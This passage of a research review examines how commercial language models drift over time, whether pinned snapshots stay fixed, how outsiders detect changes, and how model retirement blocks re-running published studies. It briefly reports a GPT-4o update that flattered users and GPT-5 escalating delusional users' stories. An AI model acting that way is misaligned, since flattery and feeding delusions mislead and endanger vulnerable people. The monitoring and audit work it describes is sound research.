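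### Bandgaps, thyroid nodules and shopping

Later studies followed services for longer or asked questions closer to real research. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) had GPT models predict bandgaps from chemical formulas over 18 months, using the same prompts and test compounds each time. The bandgap is the energy, in electronvolts (eV), that an electron in a material needs before it can carry current. They asked about each compound ten times and kept the most common answer, which should remove much of the run-to-run variation. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

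| Model | Average error over 18 months | Largest departure from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

The last column shows each model's worst date, not a typical one, and the worst result tends to get worse with more measurements. Venugopal and colleagues don't report how much the error varied between repeats on the same day, so the smaller figures may contain a good deal of ordinary variation.

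The 43% for GPT-4o is more than noise. Venugopal and colleagues trace it to a change in OpenAI's service on November 20, 2024, which shifted the error by nearly half an electronvolt within a day. The new version was public, although they call the update "undocumented". They cite OpenAI as their source for it, and the date appears in the name of the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Nobody had announced the update's effect on bandgap predictions, but a vendor could hardly list its effects on every task researchers might study.

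A 43% departure from 1.9 eV puts GPT-4o at either 2.7 eV, worse than the average for GPT-3.5, or 1.1 eV, better than the average for GPT-4. Either way, ranking the three models on that date would have given a different order from ranking them by their averages over the whole period.

In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same 12 multiple-choice cases about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer in April 2024 and March 2025, using the same prompt. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Gemini had gone from version 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro between the two tests. The number of answers that matched medical guidelines rose from eight to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from five to six for Gemini.

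Effraimidis and colleagues compared one set of answers from each date, so their counts of changed answers could reflect both drift and chance. If an unchanged chatbot gave its most common answer 80% of the time and one other answer 20% of the time, two runs would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the cases. That is about four out of 12, the number of answers that changed for ChatGPT. Seven or more changes would happen by chance about one time in 20, so Gemini's answers probably did drift, as expected after a change of model. The guidelines accept more than one option for many of the cases, and a chatbot's answers to those are likely to vary between runs. The ranking of the three chatbots against the guidelines was the same on both dates.

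*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* has a much larger sample over a shorter time. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop and had AI agents choose one of eight products from a page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate how much each influenced the choice. They did this in early August 2025 and again about seven weeks later, with close to 4,000 choices per model in the main experiment. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Each factor still affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices in the same direction, but its preference for products in the top row had grown significantly.

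A change of version had a much larger effect. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model whose name differs only by the missing word "Preview". They repeated part of the experiment with the new model. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top lowered its odds of being chosen by 7% with the preview version and raised them by 80% with the released version. The most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

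### Changes that come and go

Two measurements months apart can't show what happened in between. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned chatbots every day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The study covered Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5, all through their ordinary chat windows. Each of them rated the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions on the United States from −5 to +5, twice a day in fresh temporary chats. They also rated 15 hypothetical reforms. The table gives the average difference between two ratings of the same action:

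| Ratings compared | Claude and Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, twice on one day | 0.27–0.39 | 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 | about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 | 0.67–0.88 |

(The two Opus settings, which run the same model, differed from each other by only 0.38.)

For Claude and Gemini, waiting 25 days changed a rating less than switching to another company's chatbot. The increase from the first row to the second overstates the drift, because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but kept the order the same for both runs within a day. The new order alone probably accounts for 0.08 to 0.20 points on a scale from −5 to +5. The rest of the month added only 0.06 to 0.14 points. All five configurations ranked the last four administrations in the same order on average.

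The averages don't show three abrupt changes. One came on September 27, when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat product. Mistral's release notes had mentioned that accounts would move in phases, but the only sign in the chat window that day was a renamed option. The chatbot's comments explaining its ratings became three to four times longer, its ratings became milder, and its stated confidence fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 3. This change accounts for most of Mistral's drift.

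The other two changes were temporary. Every day Vasilyev also asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. It usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. A chatbot's statements about itself are unreliable, but the stated cutoff changed along with its judgments, so Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

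On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the share of actions that Opus 5 rated as having no effect rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. It returned to normal on the day of the release. Vasilyev doesn't know the cause, and Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July. Because Vasilyev picked out the unusual days after seeing the data, he also ran a more cautious test that compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, and found a significant difference in 11 of 12 measures.

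OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company described the withdrawn version as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed this to relying too much on short-term feedback from users. It later added that its tests before the release had looked good but had not included a specific test for flattery. A researcher who measured flattery in ChatGPT on April 26 would probably have found much more of it than one who repeated the work in May, though both could correctly have reported using "GPT-4o".

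A failed re-run is therefore hard to interpret, because the original result may have been a mistake or a correct measurement of a version that existed for a few days. Other daily and weekly tracking suggests that such sudden changes are common. Vasilyev cites work by Cen and co-authors, who queried twelve models almost every day during the 2024 US election season and found both gradual drift and sudden changes, some of which matched no known update. Nogueira and co-authors asked political questions weekly for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right that often coincided with a new release.

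### A reversal within two months

The most serious recent case comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who simulated conversations with delusional users. They tested GPT-5 in early October 2025 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, reusing the software and opening prompts of a public test called SpiralBench. They then compared their results with those SpiralBench's creator had obtained from the same alias in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour such as escalating the user's story was roughly ten times as intense as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour was roughly ten times as intense as harmful behaviour.

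The comparison used 14 conversation openings, a language model as the grader, and another hosted model, Kimi K2, as the simulated user. Any of these could have added noise. But Kirgis and colleagues ran the same comparison on GPT-4o and found roughly the same rates on both dates. If the simulated user or the grading had caused the reversal, GPT-4o's results should have changed too, so a change in the model behind the alias is more likely. The reversal also came after news reports and lawsuits about chatbots that had encouraged delusions, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to change this behaviour.

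The August and October results from Kirgis and colleagues are evidence that a finding about GPT-5's handling of delusions needs a date, and that a later test could find the problem gone or back again. Their conclusion that safety testing is practically pointless if the product can change the next day goes too far, since one of their two models stayed the same.

### How often a conclusion would change

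The studies by Venugopal, Effraimidis, Vasilyev, Allouah and Kirgis and their colleagues followed 17 services between them, if each model or setting counts once per study. For each one, it is possible to ask whether a researcher would have reached the opposite conclusion on another date:

| Study | Services | Time covered | Main conclusion reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venugopal and colleagues | 4 | 18 months | Probably for GPT-4o's rank; not shown for the others |
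| Effraimidis and colleagues | 3 | 11 months | No, though many single answers changed |
| Vasilyev | 5 | 30 days | No |
| Allouah and colleagues | 3 | about 7 weeks | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | about 2 months | Yes for GPT-5, no for GPT-4o |

That makes one clear reversal and one probable one out of 17, or roughly 6% to 12%. This is only a rough guide, because the 17 are not a random sample and cover periods from a month to a year and a half. Replacing a model with its successor is riskier, as the two Gemini versions showed.

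Reversals are most likely in findings about flattery, refusals and distressed users, because vendors deliberately adjust how their chatbots handle these. Judgments made on a clear scale over many items changed much less. The GPT models' bandgap predictions fall somewhere in between, and a numerical estimate can shift enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Over longer periods, findings about what chatbots can't do go out of date especially fast. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if their trend for September 2026 showed at most a fifth of the original effect. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% still held and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings were mostly failures that newer models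 no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in one study did not exist, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any. Findings about preferences and judgment lasted better. The study compared openly different models, so it didn't measure silent drift, but a product name eventually refers to newer models too.

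*Replication for Language Models* by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2025) is the study closest to the work of social scientists. They repeated the same labelling tasks over many months, with language models and with crowd workers. The models could be very accurate, but their performance varied from one date to another, often by more than the researchers consider acceptable. This variation also affected the statistical results that depended on the labels. Barrie and his coauthors recommend open models that researchers store and run themselves.

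Whether drift matters depends on how much a figure can change before the conclusion becomes false. If the nurse researcher wrote that more than a third of the excerpts mention workload, a fall of five percentage points from her 38% would make the claim false. Her comparison of leavers and stayers would hold up under much more drift, because a new version would have to add about 25 points to the stayers' figure alone to make the two groups equal.

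### Why the dramatic cases are better known

Chen and colleagues write that their goal was to demonstrate that substantial drift exists on simple tasks. They did not try to estimate how much a typical task drifts. They also mention an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common tests. The press repeated the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, which later proved to depend on which numbers were tested. Allouah and colleagues report in an appendix that two of three shopping agents had not changed. A reader who knows only the prominent results will expect far more drift than the average service shows.

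Chance can also produce apparent drift when a team makes many comparisons. Suppose a team tests two models on eight tasks at two dates, which gives 16 comparisons between the dates, and uses the usual 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, if the comparisons are independent. If the team writes its paper about that one result, it will report drift that never happened.

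This objection doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' larger results. In a second arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues also measured how often an unchanged version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan reviews several studies of drift in deployed models, including theirs and that of Kirgis and colleagues, and finds that none of them reports the smallest change it could have detected. This omission affects reassuring results as much as alarming ones, because a small study can easily miss a real change.

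An average score can also stay the same when a model changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained open-weight models on harmful advice to alter them, then scored them on seven kinds of behaviour. Two of the seven shifted clearly, but the overall score did not. A stable overall score is therefore weak evidence that the particular label or behaviour a study depends on has stayed the same.

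## Whether pinning a version holds the model still

Several of the changes in the previous section happened because a vendor pointed a product name or alias to a different model. Researchers can try to avoid this by pinning, which means requesting a fixed snapshot such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 instead of an alias such as gpt-4.1. Pinning should prevent these swaps, but the answers also depend on things that a snapshot doesn't fix.

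### What a snapshot fixes and what vendors promise

A snapshot fixes the weights, but the vendor can still move them to other chips, change the software that runs them, or alter a safety filter or a default setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. It may also reduce the numerical precision, storing each weight with fewer digits (0.31 instead of 0.3127, say) to make the model cheaper to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions this as a change that some providers might make quietly. Whether a model with rounded weights is still the same snapshot is a matter of definition, but the name in the researcher's code would stay the same.

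*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines what five vendors and one hosting company had committed to in their documentation and contracts as of October 29, 2026. Anthropic makes the firmest promise, that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" (quoted in Huang, 2026, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*). The promise also covers the undated names of the Claude 4.6 generation, so an undated Claude name is not necessarily an alias. But it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, where Anthropic expects only "minor differences". On July 1, 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

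OpenAI offers dated snapshots but warns that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can change the same model's output. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so even a version number in the name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the model's responses don't indicate it.

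Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. Vendors make such promises in documentation that they can edit, and they don't always keep them. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave three months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

Changes to the serving system can have large effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Three infrastructure faults, including errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers, made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although Anthropic had not released a new model.

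If the nurse researcher had sent her 50 messages of twenty excerpts at that peak, about eight messages (160 excerpts) would have been affected. If the faulty servers missed half the mentions of workload, her 38% would have fallen to 35%. A colleague who repeated the work a month later with the same model name would have got 38% and had no way of knowing why the results differed.

### The same audit a year apart

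Facchini tested gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 by repeating an audit for bias. The model acted as an investor, reading a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of the founder, then deciding whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founders varied in gender, in origin (six groups, signalled by name), and in whether they had attended an elite university in the United States, Britain or China or a less prestigious one. The model judged each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run.

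Facchini ran the audit on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later. The saved prompts from the two dates are identical to the last character. Facchini ran it a third time five weeks after the second, to show how much the answers vary over a short time. The table gives five of the nine effects Facchini measured, each as the difference in the average amount invested divided by the standard deviation.

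| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university shrank from €16,950 to €12,966, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. Tested jointly, all nine effects differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005).

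After a correction for testing nine effects at once, no single effect changed significantly under the stricter of Facchini's two tests, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 requests, as the units of evidence. The comparison of French and American names rests on 1,800 requests but only twelve names, and a quirk in how the model responds to one name would affect all 150 requests that contain it. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence about any particular effect.

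The five-week comparison makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation. None of the nine effects changed detectably between September and October 2026, and four of them, including the one for elite universities, had changed at least four times as much over the year as in those five weeks. But Facchini had only one run from each date, which is risky because results can shift within a run. The elite-university effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the study, rose from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, a larger change than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. Also, Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer in 2025, so the saved code is the only record of which model was requested.

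The evidence is stronger for Claude Fable 5.1, because Facchini recorded the model name on both dates. Between September and October 2026, its elite-university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the difference in euros nearly doubled, from about 37,000 to about 71,000. This change passed the stricter test. The service also seems to have handled requests in two different ways during the October run, since the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the remaining twenty took only 18. Facchini re-ran four other models under unchanged names after five weeks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large showed no detectable change. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved, but Facchini attributes this to the model's general instability.

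All 16 runs, across five vendors, favoured founders from elite universities. When Facchini tried six pitches on six models, the effect was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. The conclusion that language models favour founders from elite universities would therefore have been sound in both 2025 and 2026, but the size of the effect for one snapshot was valid only for its date.

A newer model can also show the same bias in a different part of a decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the advantage for elite founders fell from about 30,400 euros to 9,400. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

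### A Claude model that stopped reasoning

Huang studied yes-no bias. A model that approves of an action should say yes when asked whether it approves and no when asked whether it opposes it, but many models give the same answer to both questions. Huang varied the wording and the order of the answer options across 20 moral dilemmas to separate the causes of this bias. The supplement compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026, collected under the same model name and through the same command-line program.

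The effect of option order fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091 in size, when reasoning was turned off. The effect of question wording was 0.273 with reasoning on or off, so a researcher who had checked only the wording would have concluded that the model was stable.

The model's use of reasoning also changed. When Huang asked for a low level of reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 wrote some out in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. By August it had also begun refusing to answer two dilemmas about vets.

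The estimate of a halving is imprecise because it rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%. The program also added the current date and its own version number to each request, so the model did not receive exactly the same text in both months. That seems unlikely to explain a fall from 59% to zero. Huang could not identify the cause and found no notice from Anthropic, whose phrase "minor differences" doesn't fit a change this large.

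Other Claude models were much steadier. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time over three to fourteen days, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, as run-to-run variation would produce. Huang advises anyone who combines data from different dates to first collect part of the earlier data again and report the difference.

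### An effect that vanished in June and came back

Liu (2026) makes a much more dramatic claim about the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, which studied how one model adapts to another's verdicts. A DeepSeek model answered tasks in one of 11 styles, such as step-by-step reasoning or analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one in a standard style, and Liu's software then used winning styles more often and losing styles less often. Liu measured how far the preferences that developed on one kind of task carried over to another. A score of 0 means nothing carried over, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

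Eight runs of the experiment averaged 1.18 in May 2026, but eight more in June all scored 0. Liu concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model.

Chance can't explain the difference, since Liu's permutation test gave a p-value below 0.0001. But the eight June runs were not independent. They used the same software and connection, so a fault in either would have affected all of them. Liu has only one batch from May and one from June as evidence of why the months differ.

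The connection is a likely culprit. Liu's requests went through api2d, an intermediary that passes requests on to OpenAI and could have failed or used a different model. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect was back, at 1.25 in one direction and 0.95 in the other. If OpenAI had caused the zeros, it would have had to change the snapshot and then change it back within weeks. (Liu describes the DMXAPI test as a replication on the official API in one place, and in another writes that nobody attempted one.)

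The zeros also point to a technical fault. The software chose styles at random, so even a judge with no preferences should have left small differences between runs. A score of exactly 0 every time would be more likely if the software never adjusted its choices, perhaps because it couldn't read the judge's replies. Liu's other results support this. In a separate test, GPT-4o scored exactly 0 on two measures, and Liu discarded the result as an artefact. Exact zeros also made up 97% of the runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers, and 83% of those in a large batch with a Qwen model. A silent update remains possible, but this case is weak evidence for one.

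### How outsiders can detect a change

Researchers have developed ways to check whether a service has changed without repeating a whole study. In model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2025, the tester collects short answers to the same 25 prompts on two dates and counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date, the service has probably changed.

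Log-probability tracking uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities the service reports for the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between requests because of batch effects, so the tester uses a permutation test to compare averages over repeated requests. If a token's probability rises from 20% to 22%, detecting the change by counting how often the token appears would take about 6,500 requests on each date, by the sample-size formula for agents. A tester who can see the probabilities may need only ten. However, only 23% of the services that could be reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities.

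Chauvin and colleagues' border-input tracking detects changes in a model using only its answers. It relies on prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, from which the model calculates their probabilities, and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probabilities go from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, a change nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 99.995%.

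The tester finds such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Each check then sends five of them three times each. Three draws from an even split agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be unreliable, but this would happen with all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

The developers of log-probability and border-input tracking compared the methods on small open-weight models that they had changed by known amounts, for example with a little extra training. The score in the table is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks of one service at GPT-4.1's prices.

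| Method | What it compares | Cost per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token after "x" | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border-input tracking | First token after five near-tie prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |

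The last row comes from a later comparison that used nine models instead of five. There, model equality testing did better at temperature 0, scoring 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

The methods also differ in how small a change they can detect. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, model equality testing reliably detected the change only once half of them were gone. The algebra test detected the loss of one weight in 16, and log-probability tracking detected the loss of one in 1,024. Both log-probability tracking and border-input tracking could usually detect a single step of extra training.

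Researchers tracked log-probabilities on real services for a little over four months and found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models that companies host for others. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Renting an open-weight model from a host doesn't guarantee a fixed file the way downloading it does.

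The researchers found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This is reassuring, but they would have missed small changes because, to avoid false alarms, they counted only those at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual fluctuation. The monitoring also ended in December 2025, three months after Facchini's first audit of GPT-4.1 and long before Liu's experiment.

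Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. They monitored a separate group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.9 in the log-probability study. A public changelog confirms one of the eight, in which Together AI, a hosting company, redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with twice as many parameters. But Chauvin and colleagues chose cheap endpoints, so their rate is weak evidence about the large models that most researchers use.

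### How small a change a test can rule out

The two cheapest methods can detect changes too small to affect most studies, but they can also miss important ones. Both check only the start of the answer to a very short prompt, so they would probably have missed that Sonnet 4.6 had begun to refuse two dilemmas about vets. They also can't show whether a change affects a researcher's own task.

Kaplan proposes testing behaviour the way a laboratory checks a scale. The tester first compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. She then tests models she has altered by known amounts, to see what changes the test can detect. If she finds no change in a service, she reports how large a change the test could have missed.

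Kaplan tried this on two small open-weight models, after training them on medical advice in which the harmful share ranged from none to all. The test had 180 questions for each of two traits and reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation rather than from the AI judge that graded the answers, so adding questions improved the test more than a better judge would have.

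When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful, whereas without reasoning its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. This matters for pinned models too, because a service can reduce how much a model reasons without changing its name, as Huang saw with Sonnet 4.6. But Kaplan altered the models deliberately and has not tried the test on a commercial service.

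Facchini reported that the audit, with 5,400 requests per run, could rule out a change of 0.20 for five of the nine effects but couldn't rule out a change of 0.10 for any. A much smaller study that finds no drift has probably ruled out very little.

The nurse researcher could run a modest check of this kind with a pinned snapshot. She sets aside 200 excerpts and labels them twice on the first day, to see how much the labels vary when nothing has changed. Then she deletes a rule from the codebook and labels them again, to see whether her check detects the change. At the end of the study she labels them once more with the original codebook.

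Suppose 12 of the 200 "workload" labels differ from the first day's, six gained and six lost. The share hasn't changed, and the standard error of the difference is √12 ÷ 200, or 1.7 percentage points. She can rule out a shift of more than about 3.4 points, which is enough to support her claim that more than a third of the excerpts mention workload. To rule out a shift of more than 1.5 points, she would have to relabel all 1,000 excerpts.

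## How many published studies can still be re-run

Pinning a model snapshot helps only while the vendor keeps it running. After that, nobody can re-run the study on the original model, even if the researchers recorded its exact version.

The first well-known case was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing program code. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised the decision in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They found 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract, which they thought was an undercount. OpenAI then let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited time, but didn't say how long or whom it would accept. It advised developers to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex at some tasks.

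*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) cites a similar case. After OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, another early model, Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study.

### Two audits of published papers

Two teams have counted how many papers depend on models that vendors have withdrawn or are about to withdraw. Their figures depend on the difference between deprecated models and those that have shut down. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced a shutdown date. Researchers can still re-run a study that used the model until that date, after which the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses "deprecated" in nearly the same way, and "retired" for a model that has shut down.

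Dong and colleagues examined the 74,029 papers from 2018 onwards that were in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, on June 24, 2026. They had an open-weight model, Gemma 4, list every model that each paper used, and compared the names with the vendors' retirement dates. When they checked 100 papers by hand, 94.6% of the listed models were correct. A total of 20,575 papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic:

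| Closed models in the paper | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All of them shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The first two rows include papers that tested several models, only one of which is now unavailable, so part of their work may still be repeatable. For the 1,348 papers in the last row, nobody can re-run any of the closed-model experiments through an official service.

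The audit has two main weaknesses. First, only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. When a paper named only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date for the whole GPT-4 line, and when it named only "ChatGPT", they couldn't assign a date, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. Second, they didn't record what each paper used the model for, so a paper that used GPT-4 for one minor comparison counts the same as a paper entirely about GPT-4.

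In the second audit, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers from January 2022 to March 2026. They used GPT-4o to identify the models named in 61,077 abstracts and excluded vague names such as "ChatGPT". They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in 5,242 papers, with one mention for each model a paper named.

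In 41.6% of the mentions, the model was retired before the paper was published or less than two years afterward. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, about a year and a half. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper was published. For example, 57 of the 172 papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

The two-year limit is arbitrary, and an abstract often gives less detail about the model than the full paper. The 41.6% is also now too low. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced a retirement date of January 14, 2027 for both. Counting all 1,426 mentions of these two models would raise the share to 58%, which is too high because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two years. But 72% of all the mentions in the audit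 date from 2025 or later, so the true share is probably above half.

The extraction in this audit ran on the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which shuts down on the same day. After that, nobody can re-run it.

### What has shut down since

The audit by Dong and colleagues is also out of date, because the model its papers used most has become unavailable since June. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the last day for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI's current list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them. GPT-5 is due to shut down in six days. The last two columns show how many papers in each audit used each model.

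| Model | Retirement date | Status on December 5, 2026 | Dong and colleagues | Wolfrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 28, 2025 | Shut down | 972 | 172 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | October 23, 2026 | Shut down | 3,513 | 1,256 |
| GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 | Shut down | 6,513 | 2,466 |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | Deprecated | Fewer than 2,988 | 170 |
| GPT-4o | January 14, 2027 | Deprecated | 6,502 | 1,302 |

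The share of language-processing papers with at least one model that has shut down is therefore probably well above 34.3% by now.

The shutdowns also affect some studies of drift. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's handling of delusional users had reversed between August and October 2025, but the alias they tested, gpt-5-chat-latest, was due to shut down on July 23, 2026. Facchini repeated an audit of GPT-4.1 after exactly a year, but a third yearly audit in September 2027 would come eight months after the model shuts down. Researchers have until January 14 to test why GPT-4o's preferences seemed to vanish in Liu's experiment.

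Newer models are also being retired sooner. OpenAI served the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for more than three years. The GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 will have lasted 16 months, and Anthropic retired the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot from September 2025 after 14. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it guarantees most of its current models for only about a year after release. If a paper is published a year after its experiments, readers may have only a few weeks to re-run them.

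Hosts of open-weight models can withdraw them even sooner. Between May 30 and June 11, 2026, Sarkar tested how consistently eight such models, all on one commercial host, could extract the structure of a prompt. By August 17, the host had withdrawn four of the eight, along with six other models that the paper names. Anyone with suitable hardware can still download Gemma 3 12B, one of the four, so Sarkar goes too far in concluding that nobody can re-examine the withdrawn models.

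Retiring a model can also stop researchers from correcting their own mistakes. In an earlier version, Sarkar called the models of two Chinese companies inaccessible because requests to one of DeepSeek's models always failed. Sarkar later suspected that the study's software was to blame, since it stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds. But the host had withdrawn the model by then, so Sarkar couldn't check and retracted the claim.

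### Missing models and missing code

A study can also be impossible to re-run because its authors didn't publish working code, even if its model is still available. Of the 69 papers in Angermeir and colleagues' 2024 sample that used OpenAI's models, only 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. Thirteen of those turned out to be unusable. The team ran the other five up to 30 times each and could not fully reproduce the results of any.

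They list the faults they met in the 18 studies, and a study can have several:

| Fault | Studies |
|---|---|
| Files missing from the published materials | 6 |
| Other software needed, with no or unclear version numbers | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Outside service withdrawn | 1 |

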